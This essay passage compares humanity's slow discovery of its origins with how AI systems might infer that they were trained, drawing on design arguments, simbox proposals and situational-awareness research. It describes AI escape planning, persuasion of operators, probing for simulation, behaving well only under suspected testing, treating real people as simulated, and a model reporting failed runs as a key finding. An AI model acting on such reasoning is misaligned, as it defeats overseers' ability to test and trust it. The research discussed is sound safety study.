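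Each agent produced roughly 2,500 tokens a minute, only about eight times the reader's speed. The rest of the gain came from the number of agents. Cannell had expected roughly this in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* because of how chips use memory. By his figures, a processor of 2022 could do about a thousand operations in the time it took to fetch one byte from memory. Running a single mind very fast wastes most of that capacity, because the chip keeps waiting for the mind's stored settings. If many copies share the settings, the chip can fetch them once and use them for every copy. Present hardware is therefore better suited to running many moderately fast minds than one extremely fast one, and many minds are only useful if they can divide up the work.

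OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in groups, some trying to prove that smooth flows always stay smooth and others trying to prove the opposite. A smaller team of nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity, and OpenAI then gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. Staff occasionally used another AI tool to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on. The agents sent 2.7 million messages on this one problem, or about one per agent every 20 minutes.

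Suppose, generously, that 100 naturalists had worked full time on the origin of species from Hutton's chapter in 1794 to 1858. They would have worked about 12.8 million hours, which 10,000 agents could match in less than two months. If thinking time had been the only obstacle, a system on this scale could complete the search quickly.

But a mathematical proof needs no new observations. Everything the agents needed followed from published definitions and theorems, and they could read a stored copy of the internet, so W was zero. They also had an exact question, in four official versions, whereas the hardest step for naturalists was probably even to ask how species change.

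They may also have had the advantage of a rumour that a solution existed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the result as massive but controversial. OpenAI says it started after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. The rumours turned out to concern a related result by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw that work before its release, though it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. Even a false rumour that a problem has a solution is a reason to devote a lot of computing to it, and nobody in 1750 had heard that there was a solution to the origin of species.

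### Finding ideas in data

Natural selection was a new concept that explained many untidy facts, so a closer test is whether AI systems can form such concepts from data. Programs have been rediscovering known laws of physics for years. Science Focus describes one at Cornell University that learned Newton's second law and the conservation of momentum from a swinging pendulum in 2009, and one at MIT that worked out the laws of several simulated worlds from a bouncing ball in 2018.

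Such results depend heavily on what the researchers supply. In *minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, a discussion of an early law-finding program, one commenter pointed out that its makers had told it to look for quantities that stay constant, knowing that some existed. The commenter wrote that noticing the right hypothesis is a large part of the task. Yudkowsky called the work "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo" and agreed that it did not support his claim about superintelligence.

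Language models raise a different difficulty because they have already read about every famous discovery. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues try to get round this by restating known discoveries as puzzles without the field's own terms. For *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, Pavel Panchekha simulated 30 years of observations of a sun, a planet like Mars and a pole star, seen from a planet like Earth. He disguised the 15,000 or so measurements as unlabelled readings from some kind of "nanocircuit" and gave them to ChatGPT Pro, adding that the underlying pattern was simple and almost geometrical. He wanted to know whether the model would discover that planets move in ellipses, as Johannes Kepler did from similar data.

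The model worked for 67 minutes. It tried moving triangles and then circles, and found that the readings for Mars repeat every 2.1 years, which was Kepler's key insight. It then described the motion as a sum of two circles, but never reached ellipses for the planets. When Panchekha told it the answer, it thought for another 41 minutes and agreed that the answer was basically right. He concludes that its insight was Copernican but not Keplerian, and admits that he may have made the task too hard by hiding that the measurements were angles on a sphere.

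Even "Copernican" is a generous description of the model's formula, which fits Ptolemy's system equally well. If the Earth and another planet both circle the Sun, the planet's path as seen from Earth is the sum of two circles. The path is also a sum of two circles in Ptolemy's system, where the planet moves on a small circle whose centre moves round the Earth on a larger one. With the right sizes and speeds, the two systems predict the same positions in the sky. Still, in about an hour, the model got from unlabelled numbers to roughly where astronomy stood before Kepler. It used modern mathematics that no ancient astronomer had, and Panchekha wonders whether knowing so many techniques gave it too many hypotheses to try.

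The research group Epoch AI has tested models on invention more directly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to devise a way of training AI that would match a technique from a recent paper they had never seen. Each model got 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, adjusted for how much its method slowed training, apparently by copying older methods. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance gave them a better score. Newer models that had probably read the paper did not fully match the technique either, so the idea was hard to carry out as well as to think of.

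Those models already have successors, and Owen and Bye stress how fast progress has been, but the pattern persisted in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. A month earlier, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, had found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22 percent of runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

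These tests require work as good as that of specialists, so a model that fails them might still think of something as simple as repeated selection. But together with the Navier–Stokes proof, the results suggest that AI systems are much better at searching for an answer to an exact question than at deciding what to ask or noticing that an observation is misleading.

### Which obstacles speed removes

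Speed helps most with the shortage of investigators and the poor communication between them. A developer can start 10,000 AI investigators in an afternoon, and they can exchange results within minutes. A useful paper would not have to go unnoticed for half a century, as Wells's did.

The slowness of natural selection would also matter less. Nobody can spend 23,000 years watching a variant with a 1 percent advantage spread, but a computer can work through all 920 generations in less than a second. A reasoner that doubted whether small advantages add up could check, as Haldane did with pen and paper in the 1920s. The calculation would show only that selection could produce such changes, and the reasoner would still need physical evidence, such as fossils or measurements of finches before and after a drought, to find out whether it did.

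When observations are missing, faster thinking helps only if the facts are already recorded but nobody has put them together. A fast AI system can compare every travel book and museum catalogue in its training data, which no naturalist had time to do. If the developers removed the facts from that data, thinking faster would not recover them.

It is harder to say whether faster thinking would help find a missing concept. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting on the idea that selection accumulates. If 10,000 attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 percent. But copies of one model have the same weights and so the same tendencies in reasoning. If those tendencies lead one copy away from the idea, they will probably lead most of the others away too. OpenAI told its groups of agents to try different approaches, which should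 help, but it doesn't replace the different backgrounds of people like Hutton, Wells and Matthew, who came to selection from farming, medicine and forestry respectively.

A fast reasoner would stop searching as readily as a slow one if it were given a ready-made answer, as religion gave humans, and had no reason to doubt it. Speed also would not help if the question never came up. A restricted system may have the equivalent of centuries to think, but it would have to spend some of that time wondering where it came from, and present systems do not always use the time they have. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two research agents gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and never fundamentally changed course. Both stopped with hours left and more than half their money unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use up their budgets.

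## A maker is the wrong first guess for humans and the right one for AI

Many peoples' first guess about their origins was that they had a maker, such as a god who shaped the first humans from clay. They were wrong, and the guess gave them little reason to look for anything like natural selection. An AI system that guessed it had a maker would be right.

### The watch and the eye

In 1802 the English clergyman William Paley made the best-known case for a maker in *Natural Theology*. He argued that someone who kicks a stone while crossing a heath can suppose it has always been there, but that a watch found on the same heath needs a different explanation. The watch's spring turns a series of wheels at a steady rate, the wheels are made of brass, which does not rust, and the glass cover lets one see the hands without opening the case. The watch would not tell the time if its parts had different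 shapes or sizes or were in a different order. Paley concluded that somebody must have built it for that purpose.

Paley thought the finder could be sure of this even if the finder had never seen anyone make a watch and could not imagine how to do it. The maker might belong to another species, and the watch might keep bad time or contain parts with no apparent use. It might even contain tools with which it builds more watches. In that case an earlier watch may have produced this one, but Paley thought somebody must still have designed the mechanism, and the finder should admire the designer's skill all the more.

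Paley then compared the eye with a telescope. Light bends less when it enters an eye from water than from air, so a fish needs a rounder lens than a land animal, and it has one. Others had already argued this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Design Arguments for the Existence of God* mentions William Derham, who saw evidence of a designer in the eardrum, the eye socket and the digestive system.

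The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Arguments for God's Existence* describes two ways to read such arguments. As an analogy, the argument is that living things resemble machines, machines have designers, and similar effects usually have similar causes. As a deduction, it is that living things have features unguided nature cannot produce, so someone must have designed them. The deduction fails if natural selection can produce an eye, but before 1858 hardly anyone knew of a process that might do so, and its premise about unguided nature seemed reasonable.

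### Hume's objections

David Hume had attacked the analogy in his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, published in 1779, three years after his death. Philo, the sceptic in the dialogue, says the world is much more like an animal or a plant than a watch. Animals come from parents and plants from seeds, so perhaps worlds grow from seeds too, and comets are the seeds. He adds that on a planet inhabited only by spiders, everyone would find it natural to suppose that the world came out of a spider's belly. Philo offers these theories only to show that people have seen far too little of the universe to choose between them.

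Hume's character Philo argues that even if the world had a designer, we could infer almost nothing about who it was. A splendid ship may be the work of a stupid carpenter who copied a craft that others had improved over centuries of trials and mistakes. Many people work together to build a ship, so many gods may have built the world. Or the world may be the clumsy first attempt of an infant god who then abandoned it. Philo says a believer in design can claim that the world arose "from something like design", but "cannot ascertain one single circumstance" beyond that. Cleanthes, who defends the design argument, is pleased because all these alternatives still include a designer.

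Philo also comes close to doing without a maker. He supposes that matter keeps falling into new arrangements for ever. Most break up at once, but any arrangement whose parts happen to support one another lasts and looks planned. No animal could live unless its parts fitted together, so it is no surprise that the parts of living animals do. Cleanthes answers that people could have survived with one eye and one ear, so survival alone cannot explain why they have two. This is a good reply to Philo, whose theory, like that of Empedocles, only separates what lasts from what does not. Natural selection can answer it, because a second eye spreads if its owners leave slightly more young than their one-eyed rivals. Philo has no such answer and grants that his theory is incomplete.

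The philosopher Elliott Sober, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Arguments for God's Existence*, holds that Hume's criticisms "entirely lose their bite" if Paley was not arguing from an analogy. Hume could show that the grounds for believing in a maker were weak, but he had no better theory to offer, so anyone who wanted an explanation of the eye still had good reason to believe in a maker.

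### The same guess from inside a machine

Design arguments draw few objections when the supposed designer is a natural being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that archaeologists could identify the remains of a lost civilisation, and astronomers those of an alien one, without philosophical controversy. Objections usually start when the supposed designer is supernatural. An AI system's makers are people, and a restricted system may know a good deal about people even if its developers have removed everything about AI. It could have read about clocks, looms and printing presses. It could also notice that it spends its time answering questions in human languages about things that matter to humans. This evidence of its purpose is at least as good as the evidence Paley's finder had that the watch was for telling the time.

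A restricted system that read Hume carefully might still be wrong about its origin. Philo observes that people constantly see reason arise from birth and never from anything else. In a library without AI, every thinking being has parents, so a system that followed this evidence would conclude that it had parents too and was probably a person. The model that described an ordinary human day in its diary wrote as if it had reached that conclusion. A restricted system might look for another explanation only when it noticed facts that don't fit a person, such as having no body and no childhood to remember.

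An AI system would still easily guess that it had a maker. The timed experiments showed that purpose-based explanations appeal to people, and language models learn from text that people wrote. That text includes creation stories from all over the world, so the system would only have to apply an already familiar idea to itself.

A correct guess can end an inquiry as easily as a wrong one, so an AI system satisfied that people made it might not ask how. If it did ask, it would look for a human technique, which is at least the right kind of explanation.

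### What the guess leaves out

Paley's watchmaker "comprehended its construction, and designed its use". The developers of a language model decide what it is for, but they do not place its parts, and they understand much of the finished product poorly. The training program sets the weights so as to reduce the model's error. For each weight, it works out the slope of the error, which is how fast the error would rise if the weight increased slightly. It then moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

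new weight = old weight − η × slope,

where η controls the size of the step. This is gradient-based training.

A toy model might have a single weight w and an error of (w − 3)², which is smallest when w is 3. The slope of the error is 2(w − 3). If w starts at 0 and the step size η is 0.1, the slope is −6 and the first step moves w to 0.6. Each further step removes a fifth of the remaining distance, so after 20 steps w is about 2.97. A large model has billions of weights, and the program adjusts them all at once as it works through the text. Nobody would work out this procedure just from supposing that the model had a maker.

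Paley and Hume also imagined makers who were less like watchmakers. In Paley's example of a watch that builds another watch, the craftsman makes only the tools that produce the second watch, much as developers write a program that produces a model. Hume's stupid carpenter is even more like an AI developer, since his ship owes its quality to a long series of trials that he may not understand. Philo's team of gods also fits, because thousands of engineers, graders and chip designers contribute to a model, along with millions of people who wrote its training text without intending to help build it.

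A restricted system that had read both books could therefore come up with the idea of an automatic process that improves by trial and error. But it could also guess that it was a machine assembled by hand, a person in a locked room, a spirit that answers questions, or a character in a story. Philo puts the odds against any one of his own theories of the world at "a thousand, a million to one", and the system would have little more evidence than he did. It would need evidence about the process to find the right theory, but hardly any to guess that it had a maker.

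A system would need such details to please its graders, but the guess that it has a maker would be enough for it to act carefully in case someone was watching.

### Chalmers's sealed world

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, considered how people might safely study an AI system that could become far more intelligent than they are. He suggested building it inside a virtual world, where it could act freely without affecting the real one. Ideally nothing would ever leak out, and he called this ideal the leakproof singularity. ("Singularity" here means a runaway process in which each generation of AI designs a more intelligent one.)

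Chalmers pointed out that a completely sealed system would be useless, because its operators could not look at it. But what they see affects them, and they can let the system out. A superintelligent system that could talk to them would persuade them to do so, for example by promising to cure diseases. Even without a conversation, a system that had read enough human texts to understand human psychology could behave in ways that persuaded anyone watching. The operators must therefore also stop information from leaking in, by not talking to the system or giving it texts about people.

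The creators of an AI system's world cannot keep the system from learning anything about them, because they designed that world and "some inferences from design will be possible". Chalmers advised them to remove as many quirks as they could and any hint of a designer, but he expected a superintelligence to find quirks they had missed. In a footnote, he imagined the world's inhabitants starting an "unintelligent design" movement, which would search the world for flaws that revealed its creators' weaknesses.

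Hume thought that the inhabitants of a flawed world could infer nothing definite about its maker, whereas Chalmers expected the flaws to be the best clues. Both can be right, because what the inhabitants can infer from flaws depends on what they already know about makers. Hume's character Philo had never met a maker of worlds, so he could not know what sort of mistakes one makes. A simulated agent that had learned about programmers would be closer to the position of someone who knows how masons work and can read the tool marks on a wall. Without that knowledge, it would be closer to Philo's.

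A restricted language model has no landscape to study, but it does have training data, which its developers have edited. If they delete every document about a subject, other documents may still refer to it, and the model could notice that many references point to the same missing subject. It might then suspect that somebody had wanted to hide something, although it could not learn from the gap what it is itself.

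Chalmers argued that even in a world without clues, a superintelligence might plan its escape "on the bare possibility" that designers of various sorts existed. It could ask what different kinds of designer would want and look for actions that worked well with most of them. For this reason he thought it almost certainly impossible to confine a superintelligence that wanted to get out. He was more hopeful about earlier systems, of roughly human ability or somewhat above, and expected that operators could observe them for at least an initial period. Cannell's plan is for agents of about this level, so the two disagree less than it might seem.

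A system that suspects something about its origins can also investigate. Nate Soares, the safety researcher who doubted that capable agents would stay unsure whether they were in a simulation, argues that such an agent can test its surroundings, for example to find out whether the world is large enough to account for the agent's existence. To deceive it, its operators would have to foresee each test and fake the result, and do so more often as the system became more capable. Soares was thinking of systems more intelligent than any human. A weaker system might not know what a genuine world looks like, and one that only predicts text has no way to run an experiment. But an agent with tools and time could run experiments to learn about its origins, whereas no experiment available to Aristotle would have shown how his species began.

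### Looking inside

People who wanted to know what they were could examine bodies. Aristotle dissected many kinds of animals, and Linnaeus could compare humans with apes bone by bone. Bodies also contain relics of their history. Dawkins gives the example of the vertebrate retina, which faces away from the light. Light has to pass through a layer of nerves to reach the cells that detect it, and the nerves then pass back through the retina at the blind spot. This would be a poor design for a camera. The number of fingers is another relic. Some early relatives of land vertebrates had seven or eight digits on each limb, but the ancestor of today's species had five. Horses and cows have since lost toes, and now walk on one and two per foot.

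Evolutionary relics are much easier to recognise once one has the theory. Anatomists had known about the blind spot since the 1660s but did not infer common descent from it. Paley had also argued that flaws don't rule out a designer, since a watch that goes wrong still has a maker. A retina, like most of the evidence for common descent, reveals little about the process that produced it.

A language model usually has even less to examine. The computer uses the model's weights to produce each word, but the weights do not appear in the text the model reads, so it cannot inspect them, just as a person cannot feel individual brain cells. People can at least examine other people's brains, but a restricted system would normally have no other system to examine. Even if it obtained a file of its own weights, it would find billions of unlabelled numbers. It also cannot rely on introspection, because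 Blandfort and Pawar found that models predict their own behaviour no better than that of AI agents in general.

AI does have something like the backwards retina. Earlier language models often miscounted the letters in a word because they received text in word-sized pieces, called tokens, and not letter by letter. A system that could write a good essay but not spell out its own sentences might notice the mismatch, but without the idea of a token it could infer only that it was bad at spelling.

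Simulated agents could be even worse off. Chalmers (1990), in *How Cartesian Dualism Might Have Been True*, imagined a world like Cannell's, in which the inhabitants' minds run separately from their surroundings. Their thinking would take place on a computer in a different universe, so it would not obey the physical laws they discovered in their own world, though they would naturally suppose it did. If they looked inside their heads, they would "just find an empty box". They would probably conclude that their minds were not material, as René Descartes believed of human minds.

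In 2010 Chalmers gave a practical reason to expect such worlds. Simulating simple physics and running the minds separately takes much less computing than simulating every particle of a brain. This separation also makes it harder for agents to find and improve their own workings, unless the operators give them special access. The agents might still build computers inside their world and develop AI on them, but they would be studying that AI rather than themselves.

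On this evidence, a restricted system would be in a worse position than Aristotle to find out how it came about, and its developers could reasonably expect it to stay ignorant of training for longer than its general ability would suggest. The restrictions would be less effective at keeping it from guessing that it had a maker. The simulated dualists would be wrong about what a mind is, but they would be right that their minds did not come from the matter around them, and that could easily lead them to ask who put their minds there.

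### A judge before an explanation

Cannell is less worried about agents discovering computation than about them finding religion. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, he writes that human beliefs about the afterlife have repeatedly come to include a judge. By his account, the earliest religions tended to attach some conditions to the afterlife. The descendants of early Indo-European religion developed judgement in the West and reincarnation, usually with moral consequences, in the East. Mesoamerican peoples developed an afterlife with its own conditions. He remarks that if the human world is a test of this kind, it seems poorly designed.

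This is a quick survey, and many anthropologists think gods who punish immorality appeared late, mostly in large societies. But Cannell needs only the weaker claim that people often come to believe in a judge without good evidence of one. Paley did so too, and near the end of the book that contains his watch argument, he describes human life as a state of probation, or a test of character with a view to the life to come.

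Operators can learn little from the good behaviour of an agent that believes this. Suppose that unselfish agents always pass a test. If only one selfish agent in ten also passes, a pass multiplies the odds that an agent is unselfish by ten. If nine in ten pass because they expect a judgement, it multiplies the odds by only about 1.1. Cannell's operators could read the agents' thoughts to find out which kind they had, but he expects that doing this for every important decision would cost too much.

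Even a weak suspicion of being tested can give an agent reason to behave. Suppose it would gain g by cheating if nobody were testing it and lose L if somebody were. It does better to behave when the probability of a test is above g/(g + L). If the loss is 99 times the gain, any probability above 1 percent is enough. Peter Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Simulation Scenarios Reply to Chalmers*, makes a similar point about people. Chalmers gives a probability of at least 25 percent that humans live in a simulation. Godfrey-Smith does not take the idea seriously, but thinks anyone who gives it such a high probability should let it affect some decisions, such as whether to give money to protect distant places they will never visit.

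A suspicion might have less effect for two reasons. First, the maker may not be watching. In a reply to critics of his 2010 paper, Chalmers thought that most simulations would probably run unobserved, with their makers collecting statistics at the end, though this would not reassure an agent whose fate depended on the statistics. Second, the agent may not know what the judge wants, which was Hume's point about the infant god. If the agent thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the judge rewards decency and a 40 percent chance that the judge punishes it just as heavily, the expected loss from cheating falls to a fifth of L. In the example above, the suspicion would then have to reach about 5 percent instead of 1.

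Cannell proposes to use this second weakness. He would prefer worlds whose inhabitants do not believe in divine judgement, and he finds some hope in Confucianism and the Greek philosophers, though he notes that atheism has been rare and came late. Failing that, he would give the agents a religion whose judge cares about something unrelated to kindness. Aztec religion roughly fits. Warriors who died in battle and women who died in childbirth joined the sun, people killed by lightning or drowning went to a special paradise, and most others went to the underworld whatever they had done. But the designers can choose only the religion a world starts with, and by Cannell's own account religions change, often towards belief in divine judgement.

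Egyptian artists were painting the gods weighing a dead person's heart by about 1300 BC, more than 3,000 years before anyone published the theory of natural selection. The Egyptians believed that their conduct would be judged without knowing where their species came from. Some current models state that they suspect they are being tested, but their training text describes such tests. A restricted system would have to reach that suspicion by itself, as the Egyptians did, and it could start acting on it without knowing anything about weights or training.

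## Systems that read about AI in their training data

A child at school can learn in an afternoon where humans came from. Her textbook explains what Darwin and Wallace discovered, so she doesn't have to repeat the 2,200 years between Aristotle and Darwin. She already knows she is human, so once she reads that humans descend from earlier apes, she has nothing left to work out.

Like children who are taught about evolution, today's language models inherit an account of their origins. Their training text includes research papers, news stories and computer code that describe how companies build and test language models, so a model doesn't have to discover that training exists. But a child who learns about human evolution already knows that she is human, while a model still has to get from "language models learn by predicting text" to "I am a language model". Almost every "I" in its training text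 refers to a person, and to predict such text well a model must often write as a person would.

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) count a model as situationally aware only if it takes this step and also knows in technical detail how people develop models like it. They believed at the time that models trained only to predict text did not yet know what they were.

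### Acting on a fact from training

A model would get little use from facts it learned about itself in training if it could apply them only when someone mentioned them in the conversation. To test whether models can apply facts without such a reminder, Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots, each with one habit. For example, Pangolin answers in German, and Aardvark gives a country's international calling code. They trained GPT-3 on descriptions of these habits but not on examples of them. Then they asked it a question in English as if it were Pangolin and checked whether it answered in German.

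After training on 300 identical copies of each description, GPT-3 scored at most 6 percent across the seven chatbots, up from 2 percent before, and the researchers thought the difference was noise. After training on 300 different paraphrases of each description, it scored 17 percent. Ordinary training text is more like the paraphrases, since people describe the same fact in many ways.

A harder version mentioned only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine one document about the company with another about the habit. The best average score was 9 percent, but with one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time.

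In another experiment, a smaller model learned by trial and error to write film reviews. It earned up to one point for a positive tone and ten points for writing in German, a bonus it was not told about. Models that had read about Pangolin wrote 88 percent of their reviews in German after 500 training steps, and their average reward reached about 9.2. Models that had not read about Pangolin never discovered the bonus, and their average reward stayed below 1. A description in the earlier training text had changed what the model later learned, and a developer would fear the same effect in a model that had read about its own tests.

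Training data also contains many false claims about AI. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 conflicting descriptions of chatbots from two invented news sources, along with evidence about which source was right. When one source was right three times out of four, the model followed that source 92 percent of the time on chatbots that the evidence didn't cover.

### Working out which one it is

In the chatbot tests, the prompt named either the chatbot or its maker, so the model did not have to work out from its own behaviour which chatbot it was. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested whether a model could do this. Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three chatbots called Pangolin, Albatross and Axolotl, again without examples. Albatross answers only yes or no, and always wrongly, while Axolotl favours words that begin with a vowel. The researchers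 then showed the model a conversation in which it had apparently been answering in German, and asked for its name.

GPT-4o often replied that it was Pangolin, and did so more often after seeing German answers. It mostly failed with the other two, and seeing answers full of vowels made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. A smaller version of the model had trouble with all three. Models that had not read the descriptions never identified themselves as any of the chatbots.

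The successful case resembles Lewis's amnesiac in the library. The descriptions correspond to the books, and the answers attributed to the model correspond to the shelves he can see around him. GPT-4o had not written those German answers. They came from a model that the researchers had told to behave like Pangolin. GPT-4o still inferred its identity from them, so anyone who controls the record can mislead it.

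### A city from its distances

A developer could try to prevent this by deleting the relevant facts. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can recover a fact that appears in none of its training documents. They trained GPT-3.5 on statements that each gave the distance or direction from a place with a name such as "City 50337" to a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. One statement put City 50337 about 16,900 kilometres from Sydney.

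One distance places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A distance from a second known city gives another circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and a third distance can settle which point is right. The researchers added errors to the distances, so the model had to combine many distances to locate the city. It saw about 5,000 statements for each of five hidden cities.

The hidden city in this example was Paris. When asked for a city's real name, the models gave the right one 56 percent of the time on average. They could also use the answer to pick a food eaten in the city, giving the correct one a probability of 57 percent when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. They did both without writing out any reasoning. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements directly into the prompt, GPT-3.5 essentially failed, so it had probably worked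 out the cities during training.

Other models learned how biased a coin was from individual tosses. It takes at least 122 tosses to tell with 90 percent confidence whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 percent of the time. The probabilities that the GPT-3.5 models assigned to the two biases were enough to classify 22 of the 24 models correctly.

Treutlein and colleagues warned that their data were unusually clean and that the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer facts from hints scattered across their training data in cases that mattered for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them, and both models are now old. A current model can also reason in writing for hours, which these tests did not allow.

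### Habits that nobody described

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in a particular way without describing the behaviour to them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives an example from this work, in which a model trained to write insecure code can output the sentence "The code I write is insecure," although no such sentence was in the examples it learned from.

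Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of Betley's experiments on open models. They trained one model to prefer risky gambles, another to write insecure code, and others to get people to say a secret word. Then they asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The gambling model described itself correctly every time, the coding model about 85 percent of the time, and the word-game models between 56 and 72 percent, depending on the word and the training method.

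Training may simply push a model towards risk in everything it writes, including what it writes about itself. Bozoukov and colleagues got nearly the same self-descriptions by adding one fixed set of numbers to a model's internal activity. The set for gambling had little effect on answers about code, and vice versa, so these models probably don't rely on a single representation of themselves.

These self-reports follow large changes in behavior fairly well. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, which made them behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness rose to 0.71, and the models rated their own harmfulness at 0.62. After further training on correct answers, their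 harmfulness fell to 0.43, but their self-rating fell to 0.14, which overstated the improvement.

There is much less evidence that models know their ordinary habits. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* summarises a study by Binder and colleagues in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could. But when Blandfort and Pawar tested a wider range of behaviour, a model's behaviour correlated more strongly with other models' answers about themselves (0.35) than with its own (0.24). The largest models were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own. Perhaps a model can report a strong habit that training has just given it but not the finer details of its usual behaviour.

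A model that can describe its habits has some evidence of what training favoured. People had similar evidence of what evolution favoured. They could notice that humans like sweet food, but this didn't lead anyone to the idea of natural selection.

### Measuring what models know about themselves

Laine, Chughtai and colleagues (2024) built the Situational Awareness Dataset, the first large benchmark for situational awareness. Evans, one of its makers, lists seven categories of task. In the interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, he says the dataset has about 17 tasks and 12,000 questions, and that the team tested 19 models on it.

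Some questions ask for facts about the model, such as when it came out. Others test whether it can tell its own writing from a person's, or a training prompt from a test prompt. In one task, the prompt contains one instruction for humans and another for AI systems, and the model must follow the one that applies to it. This was surprisingly difficult for many models. The task comes close to Perry's sack because the model has to act on what it is, not just state it.

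Models trained only to predict text generally scored much worse than those trained further with human feedback. Evans points out that companies use this further training partly to make models aware of their situation. The difference suggests that models get much of their self-knowledge from developers telling them what they are, and less from reading about AI and drawing the conclusion. On this evidence, a chatbot is even further from Darwin than the schoolchild is, because she didn't need her teacher to tell her that she was human.

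By 2026, awareness of tests had begun to affect what models do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic figures showing that Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated its situation as a test, and let this shape a substantive choice, in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Models can also make the dangerous mistake of treating a real situation as a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Claude Mythos 5 had reasoned that real people it was attacking were simulated.

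### Taking AI out of the training text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch for *Alignment Pretraining*, some on ordinary web text and some on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Their filter dropped any document that contained a term such as "large language model", "OpenAI" or "HAL 9000", or that combined a word like "robot" or "AI" with a negative word like "dangerous". This removed 9.3 percent of the main training data, and the researchers replaced it with more of the remaining text.

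The filtered model averaged 48 percent on seven standard tests of general ability, and the unfiltered model averaged 49 percent. A developer could therefore remove this much text about AI without making a small model noticeably less capable, though the result might be different for much larger models.

The researchers also asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in situations that an AI system might face. The unfiltered model chose the bad action 45 percent of the time and the filtered one 31 percent. A model that understood nothing would choose at random and pick the bad action half the time, so the filtered model still had some idea of how an AI should behave, or perhaps just of how anyone should. Tice and colleagues intended the filtered model to keep basic knowledge of AI, and a neutral sentence about an AI that plays chess could pass their filter.

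But the prompts in this test began by telling the model that it was an artificial intelligence. The results therefore show how a filtered model behaves once it has been told what it is, but not whether it would have worked that out alone. The next stage of training would have spoiled a test of that anyway, because the researchers trained all their models further on 2.15 million sample conversations, about 300,000 of which came from WildChat, a collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. A developer who wanted a restricted system would have to filter or omit those conversations too.

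The experiment also shows that text about AI helps shape the behavior of a model trained on it, whereas reading the *Origin* doesn't change the reader's ancestry. When Tice and colleagues added invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1 percent of the training text, the rate of bad choices fell from 45 to 9 percent.

### The answer and the clues

If someone had destroyed every copy of *On the Origin of Species* in 1860, the pigeons and fossils Darwin used as evidence would have remained, and another naturalist could have worked out the theory again. Similarly, filtering descriptions of language models out of a system's training data may leave clues from which the system could infer its origins. How much it would have to discover for itself depends on whether its developers remove the descriptions, the clues, or both.

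| What the developers remove | Human counterpart | What the system would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A pupil with a biology textbook | Apply the description to itself |
| Descriptions of AI | A naturalist in 1858, with fossils and pigeons but no *Origin* | Put the clues together, then apply the result to itself |
| Descriptions and most clues | Aristotle | Think of the explanation with little to suggest it |

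Even the descriptions are hard to remove completely. Tice and colleagues designed their filter to catch all 230 documents in a hand-labelled set about dangerous AI and similar beings. If those documents were a fair sample, a filter that misses 1.3 percent of such documents would still have about a 5 percent chance, (1 − 0.013)^230, of catching all 230. A filter with a perfect score on this test could therefore still let through 65,000 documents from a collection containing five million of them. These would be thinly scattered, unlike the 300 paraphrases from which GPT-3 learned about Pangolin, so the model might learn little from each. Filtering can work well on narrower subjects, though. Tice and colleagues cite earlier work in which it left models deeply ignorant of particular technical topics.

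Some clues about AI appear in text about other subjects. Articles about the electricity used by data centres, or about pupils who hand in essays they didn't write, make more sense to a reader who knows that machines can write. Evans worries that if developers redact dangerous information in thousands of places, a model might work out what is missing from the surrounding text.

A restricted system would encounter other clues while in use. People would ask it to translate forty pages at once and thank it for being quick. It could also examine its own answers, as GPT-4o could in the Pangolin experiment. Because these clues are not in the training data, developers cannot filter them out, and could hide them only by limiting what people use the system for.

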